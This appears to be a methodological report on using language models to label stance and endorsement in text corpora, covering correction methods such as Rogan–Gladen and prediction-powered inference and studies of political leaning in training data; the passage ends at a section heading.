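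The researchers trained the program on FactBank, the news corpus whose annotators gave each source its own value. It scored 0.82 for finding sources and 0.86 for finding events. When the researchers supplied the correct sources and events, its labels scored 0.78 on average. It did best on claims that a source presents as certain (0.91) and worst on those presented as probable (0.51). The low score on probable claims matters because people often soften their views with "I think" or "probably".

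Software that finds names could not replace this program. Of all the belief holders and named entities that the two kinds of software found, only about 20% were on both lists. Some belief holders, such as economists, polls and "the media", are not proper names, and many people and places named in a text express no belief.

Gupta and colleagues ran the program on 370 American political books from 1993 to 2020, of which human coders had classed 133 as left-wing, 226 as right-wing and 11 as centrist. They then listed the 20 belief holders most typical of left-wing books and the 20 most typical of right-wing ones. Eleven of the 40 were opponents of the side whose books described them. For example, left-wing authors often described the beliefs of lobbyists, and right-wing authors those of George Soros. A simple count of whose beliefs a book presents would therefore mix the author's allies with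 opponents.

A political scientist on the team, not the program, judged who was an ally and who was an opponent, mostly from general knowledge and sometimes by reading the sentences.

### The eight passages, labelled

The table shows the labels a careful annotator would give the view "Cars should be banned from the city centre". The last column shows the author's stance as it would appear to a reader who saw only the sentence containing those words.

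| Passage | Source chain | Mode | Author's stance | Last source's stance | Author's stance from one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | ⟨resident⟩ | Endorsed | For | For | For |
| News report | ⟨reporter, council, survey respondents⟩ | Reported | Neutral | Six in ten for | Neutral |
| Direct quotation | ⟨journalist, Maria Holt⟩ | Quoted | Neutral | For | Neutral |
| Rebuttal | ⟨letter writer, "people"⟩ | Rebutted | Against | For | Neutral |
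| Parody | ⟨columnist, pretended campaigner⟩ | Mocked | Unclear | For | Unclear |
| Novel's character | ⟨novelist, narrator, Ines⟩ | Fictional | Unknown | For | Neutral |
| Debate speech | ⟨student, advocate⟩ | Role-played | Neutral | For | For |
| Grammar exercise | ⟨workbook author⟩ | Other | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

With full information, one of the eight authors endorses the ban and one opposes it. From single sentences alone, two appear to endorse it and none appears to oppose it. The rebuttal and the debate speech account for the difference, because both depend on context outside the sentence. Without its context, the sentence from the novel looks like a quotation in a newspaper.

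The final step depends on the question. Someone measuring what the texts endorse should use the column for the author's stance, which gives an endorsement share of 1/8. Someone who wants to know what people in the city think should also use the survey respondents and Maria Holt, and perhaps the "people" in the letter, though only an opponent reports their view. Ines, the advocate and the pretended campaigner are also labelled "for", but none is a real person with a preference. The mode needs its own label because a program adding up everyone who supports the ban would otherwise count Ines alongside the baker.

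### Four label schemes

Mohammad and colleagues' scheme labels a tweeter as in favour of a target, against it, or neither. The collection has 4,870 tweets and six targets, including atheism, feminism and Donald Trump. At least eight people labelled each tweet. They judged fewer than 1% of the tweets neutral, so the researchers merged "neutral" with "no clue". Someone who sees merit on both sides therefore gets the same label as someone whose tweet doesn't reveal a view.

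The instructions also said that people can show a stance by retweeting or echoing somebody else. Under this rule, a tweet containing only Maria Holt's words could count as support for the ban, so a program trained on these labels may treat quotations as endorsements.

Nineteen teams entered the main part of the competition. The best scored 0.678, slightly more than the 0.652 for always guessing the more common of "for" and "against" for each target. The organisers' simple classifier, which looked at short runs of words and letters, beat every team with 0.690. The hardest tweets expressed an opinion about something other than the target. For example, a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate suggests opposition to Trump without naming him. The winning program scored 0.445 on such tweets and 0.725 on the others.

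Another competition, Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), concerned values rather than targets. Programs had to find which of 19 values, such as security, a sentence refers to, and then decide whether the sentence attains or constrains that value. The sentences came from about 3,000 news articles and political texts in nine languages. According to GESIS, a German social science institute, a text attains a value if it describes a past, current or hypothetical situation that fulfils the value at least partly. The author need not approve of that situation, so "The new barriers have made Market Square safer" attains security even if the writer hates the barriers.

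Mendu and colleagues divided web pages about harmful subjects into "topical" pages, which discuss the subject, and "toxic" pages, which promote it. An article on preventing suicide is topical, whereas a page that romanticises suicide is toxic. Two experts labelled 491 pages, and their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works for larger groups of annotators. With a carefully tuned prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.83 at finding the toxic pages, and Perspective scored 0.63.

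GPT-4o scored much lower on hate and violence, at 0.67. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that only report what one party said about another, where mention and endorsement are easiest to confuse. They also trained a cheaper classifier on GPT-4o's labels, and most of its false alarms were pages of this kind. The classifier's overall score of 0.85 measures how well it imitates GPT-4o, so it is little evidence of whether experts would agree with its labels.

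The next table applies all four schemes to three of the invented passages. The Touché row covers only the sentence that contains the view, and the last row treats the car ban as if it were one of the listed harms.

| Scheme | Resident's blog | News report | Letter against the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad and colleagues | For | Neither | Against |
| Gupta and colleagues | Resident committed | Respondents committed, reporter not | "People" committed, letter writer not |
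| Touché | Security attained | Security attained | Security attained |
| Mendu and colleagues | Promotes | Discusses | Discusses |

Only the first scheme labels the letter writer as an opponent, but it leaves out the survey respondents. Gupta and colleagues' scheme includes the respondents but leaves out the letter writer's opposition, because the program processes one sentence at a time and the opposition comes in the next sentence. Dividing text into discussion and promotion is enough to calculate an endorsement share, but it puts neutral reporters and angry opponents in the same group. A scheme for measuring preferences would need the full source chain from Gupta and colleagues, the simple "for" and "against" labels from Mohammad and colleagues, and more than one sentence of context.

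### How accurately language models label stance

The most recent scores are fairly good, though the models still mislabel more than a fifth of the texts. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) tested models on 3,006 English examples, each pairing a text with a target. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 chose the right label for 78.5% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for 74.8%. On 2,584 examples from Chinese conversations, they scored 74.7% and 72.5%. Results on the Chinese examples have improved quickly. The best program in the 2025 paper that introduced them had an F-score of 0.44, compared with 0.74 for GPT-5.6.

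Running the English test with GPT-5.6 cost $3.90, or about $1,300 per million texts. Jev, a specialised "decision model", was nearly as accurate (78.1%) at about $25 per million. At these prices, a researcher can afford to label every passage a search retrieves, though probably not every page of a web-scale corpus.

Older models can do well with more elaborate instructions. *MSME* (2025) reports an average score of 0.63 on five of the targets from the 2016 competition for prompts that ask a model to reason step by step. A system that divides the work into stages and consults several "experts", all played by a language model, averaged 0.77 with GPT-4o and 0.75 with the older GPT-3.5. But these tweets and their labels have been online for a decade, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

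People don't always agree on stance, so a model's agreement with a person should be compared with how often two people agree, not with 100%. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) reports that two people who labelled stance in 150 sentences from reporting on the war in Ukraine agreed on 86% (kappa 0.77). The small model phi-4 agreed with one of them on 72.7% (kappa 0.62), about 13 percentage points less than the other person did.

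**Quoted and reported views.** Models do far worse when the view belongs to somebody other than the author. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) tested seven models on FactBank. For a sentence such as "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", a model had to work out that the company is committed to the claim about the routers and the author isn't. The best score was 0.79 for authors' own commitments (OpenAI's o1) and 0.25 for those of the people and organisations they cite (DeepSeek's R1).

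R1 made 326 errors on cited sources. It chose the wrong source, often the author, in 123 of them, missed an event or labelled something that wasn't one in 150, and misjudged the stance in only 53. A model got credit only if the source, event and label all matched. The same rule applied to scores for the author's own stance, but there a model doesn't have to search for the source. Models from 2026 would presumably do better, but a high score on ordinary stance tests is poor evidence of that, since those tests usually cover only the stance of each text's writer.

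**Irony.** Sarcasm detectors flag many sincere tweets as sarcastic, and models can also take sarcastic remarks literally. In one example from *Commander-GPT*, a model using step-by-step reasoning took "the pa welcome center is hopping today" at face value, and another method tended to treat any hashtag as a sign of sarcasm. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* adds that the cues vary between cultures, so a model trained mainly on American text may misread jokes from elsewhere.

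Irony is sometimes easier to label than stance. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on six labelling tasks. One of them, Zephyr, got its best score, 0.80, for detecting irony and only 0.47 for stance on abortion.

None of these datasets was designed to test stance in novels. Models can identify the speaker of a line of dialogue quite accurately, but this is weak evidence about whether they would wrongly attribute the speaker's view to the novelist. Until someone tests this, it would be safer to identify fiction from titles and publishers' information and exclude it from the count of endorsements.

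### When the labelling model supplies the opinion

Random mistakes are less of a problem than mistakes that favour one side. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four models 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos and asked whether each was positive, negative or neutral. Each statement appeared once with no party named and once for each of four parties. For example, the models labelled both "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" and the same sentence attributed to the far-right Freedom Party.

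Adding the Greens' name to a statement made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to label it "positive", and adding the Freedom Party's name made them 17.2 points more likely to label it "negative". In an earlier experiment with the same statements, these two names also affected the labels given by ten human coders, but the names of the two parties nearer the centre did not. All four names affected the models' labels, and the effects were stronger than those on the human coders.

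A party's name is evidence of what it means by "objective", and a well-informed reader would use it, so one could defend the models for doing the same. But suppose a researcher wants to find out whether the Greens have become less welcoming to immigrants. If the model labels vague sentences according to what Greens usually believe, the results will show little change even if there has been some. Similarly, a model that labels vague sentences in a corpus as if cyclists usually want car bans could overstate how many of them do.

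The way a text is written can also affect its label. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) sorted posts by how hard they are to read and by whether a program classed them as African American or Standard American English, then compared posts with the same true stance. The five models, all small or old by now, tended to label simply written posts as favouring marijuana. They also linked African American English with opposition to Donald Trump, but the effects of dialect were mostly small. On abortion, the difficulty of the text made little difference.

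Models may also avoid strong labels. In Kotte's stance task, people had labelled 67.5% of 280 tweets about abortion as against legalisation. All three models labelled less than half that way (27.9% for Zephyr and 43.9% each for Mistral and Qwen), and many of the opposing tweets they missed were labelled neutral instead.

Changing the prompt did not solve this. Asking for brief reasoning raised Mistral's figure to 53.9%, but adding a reminder about safety and fairness lowered it to 37.1%. Kotte suspects that training models to give socially acceptable answers pushes their answers towards the middle, but the three models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show this. They are also much smaller than GPT-5.6, and stance was tested only on abortion.

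Such errors differ from model to model. On hate speech, Mistral wrongly flagged 60.4% of the harmless tweets and Zephyr 23.9%, so a researcher who changed models halfway through a project could mistake the difference between them for a trend. Prompts also don't transfer well between models. The prompt Mendu and colleagues tuned for GPT-4o scored 0.83 with that model, 0.64 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with the smaller Gemma 2. Anyone who publishes labels should therefore name the exact model and print the prompt.

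A model can label text consistently and still be biased. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites a finding that GPT-4's repeated ratings of political stance agree with each other more than people's do. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers' experiment, the two Llama models gave almost identical answers across ten runs, but the better one agreed with the human coders at an alpha of only 0.56, and values below 0.67 are usually considered poor.

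A researcher can check for these biases by copying the Austrian design, changing the speaker's name, party or dialect in 100 passages from the corpus while keeping the claim, and counting how many labels change. If many do, hiding names from the model may help, although it also hides information that a good reader would use.

### When people disagree about the label

All of these accuracy figures treat the human label as correct. In the 2016 competition, annotators agreed 73.1% of the time. Mohammad and colleagues then kept only the tweets on which at least five of eight people agreed, which raised agreement to 81.85%. This is a sensible way to build a test, but a corpus also contains tweets like the ones they removed, so a program will probably score higher on the test than it would on ordinary text.

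Some disagreement comes from careless work or vague instructions. Mendu and colleagues' two experts discussed the pages they disagreed about and used the discussion to improve their guidelines. Other disagreement remains however carefully people read, because the text can be read in more than one way. For example, "The council will get round to banning cars when hell freezes over" could express frustration or relief.

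Majority voting hides this uncertainty. Suppose eight people label 100 passages. For 40 passages, five people see an endorsement and three don't, and for the other 60 nobody sees one. A majority vote gives 40 endorsements. Counting each passage by its share of the votes gives 40 × 5/8, or 25. If the three dissenters overlooked something, 40 is the better figure. If the passages really are ambiguous, 25 is probably closer, and the endorsement share is best reported as roughly 25% to 40%.

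Votes also hide who disagrees. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people rated the stance of the same 200 or so texts. One rated closer to the middle of the scale, while the other two and most of the model judges favoured extreme ratings. Taking the median will usually overrule such a rater, who may read the way a large part of the public does. Adding model judges that share the majority's habits would make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

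Trained annotators and ordinary readers can also disagree as groups. Gupta and colleagues first tried to collect new labels from crowdworkers, but these differed greatly from those of FactBank's trained annotators, so they used only FactBank. That suited their purpose, which was to find what a source commits to under fixed rules. A researcher who wants to know how a text strikes its readers would be better served by the crowdworkers' labels. Keeping every annotator's label is worthwhile in either case, because later researchers can't recover the individual votes from a majority label.

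## Estimating the true share from imperfect labels

After a program has labelled every passage, the share it marked as endorsing the view is correct only if the number of passages it wrongly marked equals the number it missed, which happens only by chance.

Suppose a program correctly labels 95% of the passages that endorse a view and 95% of those that don't. In a corpus of 100,000 passages, 1,000 endorse the view. The program finds 950 of them but also wrongly flags 4,950 of the other 99,000, so it reports an endorsement share of 5.9%, almost six times the true 1%. If half the passages endorsed the view, the same program would report the correct share, because it would miss 2,500 endorsements and wrongly flag 2,500 other passages.

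When endorsements are rare, finding more of them barely changes the estimated share. A program that caught all 1,000 would report 5.95%, which is slightly worse. Cutting the false alarms from 5% to 1% would lower the figure to 1.9%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about content that breaks a platform's rules. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the estimate is good either, since a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

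Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, measured how labeling errors affect an estimated share in real texts. Flan-UL2, an older open model, labeled 500 texts from a misinformation test with 77.6% accuracy, above the 70% that other researchers had suggested might be enough for some studies of totals. The share estimated from its labels was still wrong by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals around that share contained the true value only 0.6% of the time.

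### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Doctors have the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It uses two rates:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real endorsements that the program labels as endorsements.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other passages that it labels as endorsements.

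The share the program reports is the endorsements it finds plus its false alarms:

observed share = TPR × true share + FPR × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

GPT-4's error rates in the misinformation test by Gligorić and colleagues give an FPR of 0.2344 and a TPR of 0.9611. If 20% of the passages in a corpus use misinformation rather than mention it:

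observed share = 0.9611 × 0.20 + 0.2344 × 0.80 = 0.3797

true share = (0.3797 − 0.2344) ÷ (0.9611 − 0.2344) = 0.20

GPT-4 would report 38%, and the formula recovers 20%. The same calculation for other true shares shows how much the raw figures hide.

| True share of uses | Share GPT-4 would report |
|---|---|
| 1% | 24.2% |
| 5% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 38.0% |
| 50% | 59.8% |

One view could have five times as many real uses as another (5% against 1%) and look only slightly more popular.

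*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction works only if the program does better than guessing, meaning its TPR is higher than its FPR. If the two rates are close, the formula divides by a small number, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable. The correction turns a one-point error in the reported share into a 1.4-point error with GPT-4's rates and a 2.4-point error with GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

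The two rates are estimates too. Gligorić and colleagues give GPT-4's false positive rate a margin of ±2.74 points, which alone would put the corrected share anywhere from 17% to 23%. They had far fewer hate speech texts, so the margin for those is ±8.57 points, and a true share of 20% could be estimated at anywhere from 10% to 28%.

For rare views, the corrected share can be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar (3.2%), and the researchers set the corrected share to zero whenever the model labeled less than 3.2% of pairs similar. This is reasonable for a single estimate, but averaging hundreds of such estimates for rare views would give too high a figure, because raising the negative estimates to zero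 leaves the overestimates in place.

### Error rates from the wrong kind of text

The formula recovered exactly 20% because the example used the same error rates to produce the observed share and to correct it. In a real corpus, the error rates behind the observed share may differ from those used in the correction.

A false positive rate is an average over everything that isn't an endorsement. GPT-4's 23.44% comes from replies to misinformation, but a corpus also contains news reports, parodies and workbook exercises. Suppose that most of the mentions in a corpus are plain news reports and that GPT-4 mislabels only 5% of the mentions as uses. If the true share of uses were 20%, it would label 23.2% of the items as uses, and correcting that figure with the published rate would give −0.3%. If the mentions were harder than the published ones, with a false positive rate of 35%, the corrected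 share would be 33%. A researcher would know that a negative share was wrong, but could easily believe 33%.

A program's overall false positive rate can change even when its accuracy on each kind of text stays the same. If it misreads 23% of rebuttals and 5% of news reports as endorsements, the overall rate will fall when news reports become a larger share of the text. A correction based on last year's rate would then be wrong for this year's text.

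The error rates also have to describe the same unit as the share. Error rates for single sentences, for example, can't correct a share of whole documents. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a program that checks the work of automated agents, had a detection rate for patterns of error, but the correction required one for individual turns of a conversation. It therefore treats its corrected figures as an illustration rather than a measurement.

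The safest remedy is to measure the rates on a random, hand-labelled sample from the corpus itself. That sample can already be used to estimate the endorsement share without the program, so the machine labels are useful only to the extent that they improve this estimate.

### Estimating shares without labelling each passage

Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, start from the observation that social scientists usually want the proportion of documents in a category, not a label for each one. Their method estimates the proportions directly from patterns of words:

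share of corpus with a pattern = sum over categories of (share of the category with the pattern × the category's share of the corpus)

A computer can count the left side across the whole corpus. The hand-labelled sample shows how common each pattern is within each category, which leaves only the categories' shares unknown. For example, suppose "nonsense" appears in 5% of the hand-labelled passages that endorse a car ban, in 30% of those that don't, and in 25% of the whole corpus. If e is the endorsement share:

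0.25 = 0.05 × e + 0.30 × (1 − e)

This gives e = 0.20 without anyone deciding whether any particular unlabelled passage endorses the ban. The real method combines many patterns, so it doesn't depend on one word. The Rogan–Gladen correction is the special case in which the program's label is the only pattern.

The hand-labelled passages need not contain the same mix of categories as the corpus, but the language within each category must be the same in both. If opponents of the ban stop writing "nonsense" and start writing "with respect, I disagree", the estimate will be wrong. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2023), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, acknowledge this weakness and a second one, which arises when the language in different categories is similar. Their improved version did substantially better across 73 datasets. Rebuttals are probably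 still difficult for any such method, because they repeat so much of what they reject.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach keeps the machine labels and uses the hand-labelled sample to measure how far they are off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate a share like this:

estimate = machine share in the corpus − (machine share in the sample − human share in the sample)

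Suppose a program marks 38% of a million passages as endorsements. People then read 500 of the million, drawn at random. The program had marked 40% of these as endorsements, and the readers find that 21% are. The program's figure is 19 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for the corpus is 38 − 19, or 19%. This is slightly below the readers' 21% because the program marked a larger share of the sample than of the corpus.

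The method works even if the program is inaccurate, but an inaccurate program won't make the estimate more precise. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used image labels to estimate the fraction of galaxies with spiral arms. Showing that the fraction was above 20% took 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it.

GPT-4's error rates on misinformation would bring no such saving. With a true share of 20% and 500 hand labels, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points with the method and 3.5 points without it, because the false alarms add as much uncertainty as the machine labels remove. A refinement called PPI++ gives the machine labels a weight, λ:

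estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (machine share in the corpus − machine share in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, while λ = 0 ignores the machine labels. For GPT-4's error rates, the best λ is about 0.5, which reduces the margin of error to 2.8 points. The 500 hand labels then give the same precision as about 780 hand labels used alone.

The basic method assumes that the sample and the rest of the corpus come from the same source, and that nobody trained the program on the sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version for when the categories have become more or less common but each still looks the same. They used hand labels from 2013 to help count plankton in pictures from 2014.

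### Design-based supervised learning

A simple random sample is inefficient when endorsements are rare. If 1% of passages endorse a view, a random sample of 100 will contain one endorsement on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. Sampling the passages that the program has flagged at a higher rate makes sense, as long as the calculation accounts for the different rates.

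The method of Egami and colleagues, design-based supervised learning, does so. A model predicts the human label from the machine label and anything else that might help, such as the length of the passage. Each passage that somebody reads then gets an adjusted label:

adjusted label = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of being read

Unread passages keep their predictions, and the estimated share is the average of these predictions and the adjusted labels across the whole corpus. For example, a flagged passage might have a prediction of 0.5 and a 1 in 10 chance of being read. If the reader finds an endorsement (a human label of 1), the adjusted label is 0.5 + 0.5 × 10, or 5.5. If not, it is −4.5. Neither number is meaningful for a single passage, but each passage read also stands in for nine similar ones that nobody read, so the errors cancel on average across the corpus,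 even if the predictions are poor.

The researcher must know each passage's chance of being read, and that chance must be above zero. A researcher who reads only flagged passages can't use the method, because they would never see the endorsements that the program missed. Reading whichever passages look interesting doesn't work either. The whole corpus must also be available at the start, so this year's hand labels can't simply be reused next year.

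On the misinformation texts, 100 hand labels were enough to remove the 9-point bias, and the confidence intervals contained the true share 96.2% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone. On a test of toxic language, where Flan-UL2's share was wrong by 34.8 points, adding the machine labels reduced the typical error only from 5.0 points to 4.9.

### Tests on stance and opinion

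Most recent tests estimate how labels relate to something else, such as the type of newspaper, rather than a plain share. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the design-based method with prediction-powered inference on four datasets. Both were more accurate on average than hand labels alone, and the design-based method usually had the smaller error. But on misinformation it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and hand labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. The methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

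*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) includes a test that estimates how strongly stance on global warming is associated with "affirming devices", wording that presents a claim as true. The study uses part of the labelling budget to learn where the language model tends to be wrong, then chooses which texts people should label based on those errors. All three methods that used machine labels got more from the same number of human labels when they updated that choice as the labels came in.

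The closest test to labelling endorsement is in *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026). One of its datasets has 3,575 news sentences that people sorted into fact, the writer's opinion, or a mixture. Wang and Li asked three models for the probability of each category, then compared using those probabilities with using only the most likely category. Both methods estimated the difference between centrist outlets and those on the left or right, with people reading 100 sentences.

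Human labels alone gave a typical error of 12.35 points. Adding labels from Qwen3-32B, an open model, with a prediction-powered correction did not improve on this (12.40 points), but using the model's probabilities in place of its labels reduced the error to 9.82 points. Without human correction, the probabilities did worse than the labels (16.80 points against 12.27). Across three datasets and three models, probabilities always reduced the error after correction, by 3% to 21% with the prediction-powered method and by 1% to 4% with the design-based one. It therefore seems sensible to save the probabilities and correct them with human labels before relying on them.

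All these methods use human labels to correct for the machine's errors, but the human labels may also be wrong. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) also corrects for mistakes in the human labels, using a random sample of them that someone has checked.

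### What to count, and how often

Even with perfect labels, the endorsement share depends on what counts as one unit. Here is a small invented corpus about the car ban, in which one article appears on ten websites.

| Text | Authors | Documents | Passages with the view in each | Tokens per passage | Endorses the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner's blog posts | 1 | 4 | 2 | 50 | Yes |
| Agency article quoting Maria Holt | 1 | 10 copies | 1 | 100 | No |
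| Council report | 1 | 1 | 6 | 200 | No |
| Letters in favour | 2 | 2 | 1 | 100 | Yes |
| Letter against | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | No |

The endorsement share can be anything from 21% to 67%.

| Unit | All copies kept | One copy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | 37% | 56% |
| Document | 33% | 67% |
| Author | 50% | 50% |
| Token | 21% | 30% |

The author row is the right one for questions about what people want, but it is accurate only if the bylines are correct. If software lists the ten websites as the article's authors, the share falls from 50% to 20%.

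Someone asking what a language model learned from should count tokens, because the model trains by predicting each token and so has more to learn from a long passage. The count should include any copies the developer left in. Developers may also repeat some sources on purpose, and those tokens should be counted each time the model sees them.

Copies also multiply labelling mistakes. If a program mislabels the agency article as an endorsement, the share of passages labelled as endorsements rises from 37% to 74% with all ten copies, but only from 56% to 61% with one. So it is usually better to label one copy and multiply the result afterwards if the question calls for it.

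A correction has to use the same weights as the share it corrects. For example, a program that does well on short posts but badly on long reports could have a low false positive rate per passage and a high one per token. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes the same problem for platforms that weight posts by how many people see them. If the program makes more mistakes on widely seen posts, error rates from an unweighted sample will give the wrong correction. With the design-based method, the researcher can take a weighted average of the adjusted labels instead of an unweighted one.

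Margins of error should also account for shared authorship, since eight passages by one campaigner are not eight independent opinions. For the same reason, the study of AI reviewers redrew whole papers at random 10,000 times, each with all its pairs, and checked how much the result varied. A corpus of opinions can be treated the same way by redrawing whole authors, with everything they wrote.

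## What stance-labelled studies of training corpora have found

Most research that labels stance in training corpora concerns politics, partly because political surveys give researchers something to compare the text with. Researchers usually have a language model classify each document by which side of an issue it supports. The two most detailed studies check some of these labels against human labels but don't correct their reported totals for the errors they find.

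### Supreme Court cases in five corpora

Xu and colleagues began with a survey of Americans' opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases about subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people answered each question by choosing one of two positions.

For each case, the researchers searched five corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile) for a few topic words and the names of the parties. For *Baze v. Rees*, a challenge to execution by lethal injection, the terms were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". They kept only documents shorter than 4,000 words. In *Fulton v. Philadelphia*, a dispute over adoption by gay couples, this limit removed 54 of the 113 matching documents in Dolma. Between 57 and 2,005 documents remained per case.

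Xu and colleagues then had Llama 3 70B, an open model, rate each document's support for a one-sentence opinion from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive), or answer "Not related". They averaged the ratings for each case and converted the average into a probability of supporting the Court's decision. The opinion in their sample prompt is that state and local governments should be able to ban handguns, but the Court ruled the other way in that case. Anyone who reuses the ratings should therefore first check whether each opinion agrees with the Court's decision.

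A research assistant rated some of the documents (80 according to the main text, 60 according to the appendix) using the same instructions as Llama. The assistant's ratings and Llama's had a Spearman correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that both ranked the documents in the same order. The correlation between two people who rated the same 20 documents was 0.76, so Llama's ratings matched a person's almost as well as another person's did.

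Xu and colleagues also recalculated each average 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the documents. The full average always lay within the range of the results, which was almost bound to happen. This shows that no small group of documents determined the average, but Llama could still have misread every news report in the same way.

The researchers put the survey questions to eight language models, 30 times per case, and compared the answers with the corpora and with the survey. Across the 32 cases, the answers from OLMo-Instruct correlated at 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus it was trained on. The correlation for an earlier stage of the same model was 0.57. The models' answers generally did not correlate significantly with the survey.

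A correlation of 0.63 is substantial, but it accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the model's answers between cases. Not every model fit the pattern. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had no significant correlation with the corpora. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democrats in the survey, and the difference was not significant in a test designed for overlapping correlations.

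GPT-4o also matched Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR significantly better than it matched the human groups. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's training data, which may include similar web pages, so a good match between a model and a corpus doesn't show that the model learned its opinions from that corpus.

Llama 3 70B rated the documents in this study and was also one of the eight models tested. If it tends to read vague documents as supporting the side it prefers, and the other models have similar preferences, its ratings will overstate how closely the corpora match the models. Llama didn't rate the survey answers, so this bias wouldn't affect them. The labelling could therefore account for part of the gap between how well the models match the text and how well they match people. A second set of ratings, from an unrelated model or from people, would show how large that part is.

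### How the corpora compare with the survey

According to Xu and colleagues, the five corpora have similar political leanings, which differ from those of the people surveyed. Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR correlate highly with one another and less with C4 and the Pile, perhaps because their makers selected the text differently. If the corpora and the public disagree, a model that follows its training text will tend to differ from public opinion.

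The disagreement doesn't show that people write the opposite of what they think. People who write about Supreme Court cases include many journalists, lawyers and campaigners, whereas the survey asked the general public. The documents may also come from different years than the survey, which took place in 2010, 2020 and 2021.

The scoring also makes the two hard to compare. Survey respondents had to choose a side, but a document can be neutral, and neutral documents pull the average towards the middle. Suppose 100 documents discuss banning cars from the city centre. Twenty strongly endorse the ban and get a 5, and the other 80 are neutral news reports and get a 3. The average is 3.4, which becomes 60% if ratings convert linearly to probabilities. Yet all 20 authors who took a side want the ban. Adding more neutral news to the corpus would therefore make opinion look more evenly divided, even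 if the documents for and against the ban stayed the same.

### Eight policy issues in the data behind three models

Ceron and colleagues sampled documents at random instead of searching for keywords, which avoids missing a view because of its wording. In the first version of their study, from 2025, they drew 100,000 documents from Dolma and then 200,000. A program classed 4.1% of the smaller sample as left-leaning and 1.5% as right-leaning, compared with 4.3% and 1.6% of the larger one. So chance had little effect on the results, but if the program misclassified a certain kind of document, it would do so in both samples.

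The 2026 revision covers the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, class each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If one model labels a document left- or right-leaning and the other labels it neutral, the document gets the left or right label. If they choose opposite sides, it gets Gemma's label.

On average, about 5.4% of the documents in the pretraining corpora had a political leaning, compared with about 2.5% in the data for later training. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining corpora, 4.5 in the data used to teach OLMo which answers people prefer, and 6.3 in the example conversations it learns to imitate. In the first version, the factors ranged from 2.3 to 12. Both the labelling model and the OLMo data have changed since, so we can't tell how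 much of the difference comes from each.

The researchers tested the labels on American news articles that people had already classified. Qwen alone found 51% of the left-leaning articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones, which suggests the true imbalance could be larger than reported. But it also labelled about 10% of the neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. If that happened throughout a corpus, false alarms alone would exceed the 5.4% that the two models flagged. The false-alarm rate must be much lower for recipes and product pages than for news, so this test's error rates can't be used to correct the corpus totals.

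Ceron and colleagues also used web addresses to estimate the balance, classing 94 American news outlets by the leaning of their articles and counting the documents from each. In RefinedWeb, Falcon's corpus, 85.9% of the matching documents came from left-leaning outlets. The figures for OLMo's two pretraining sets were 84.6% and 79.9%. This supports the direction of the imbalance, but 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so the result would have been nearly as lopsided if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents.

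### From documents to a stance score

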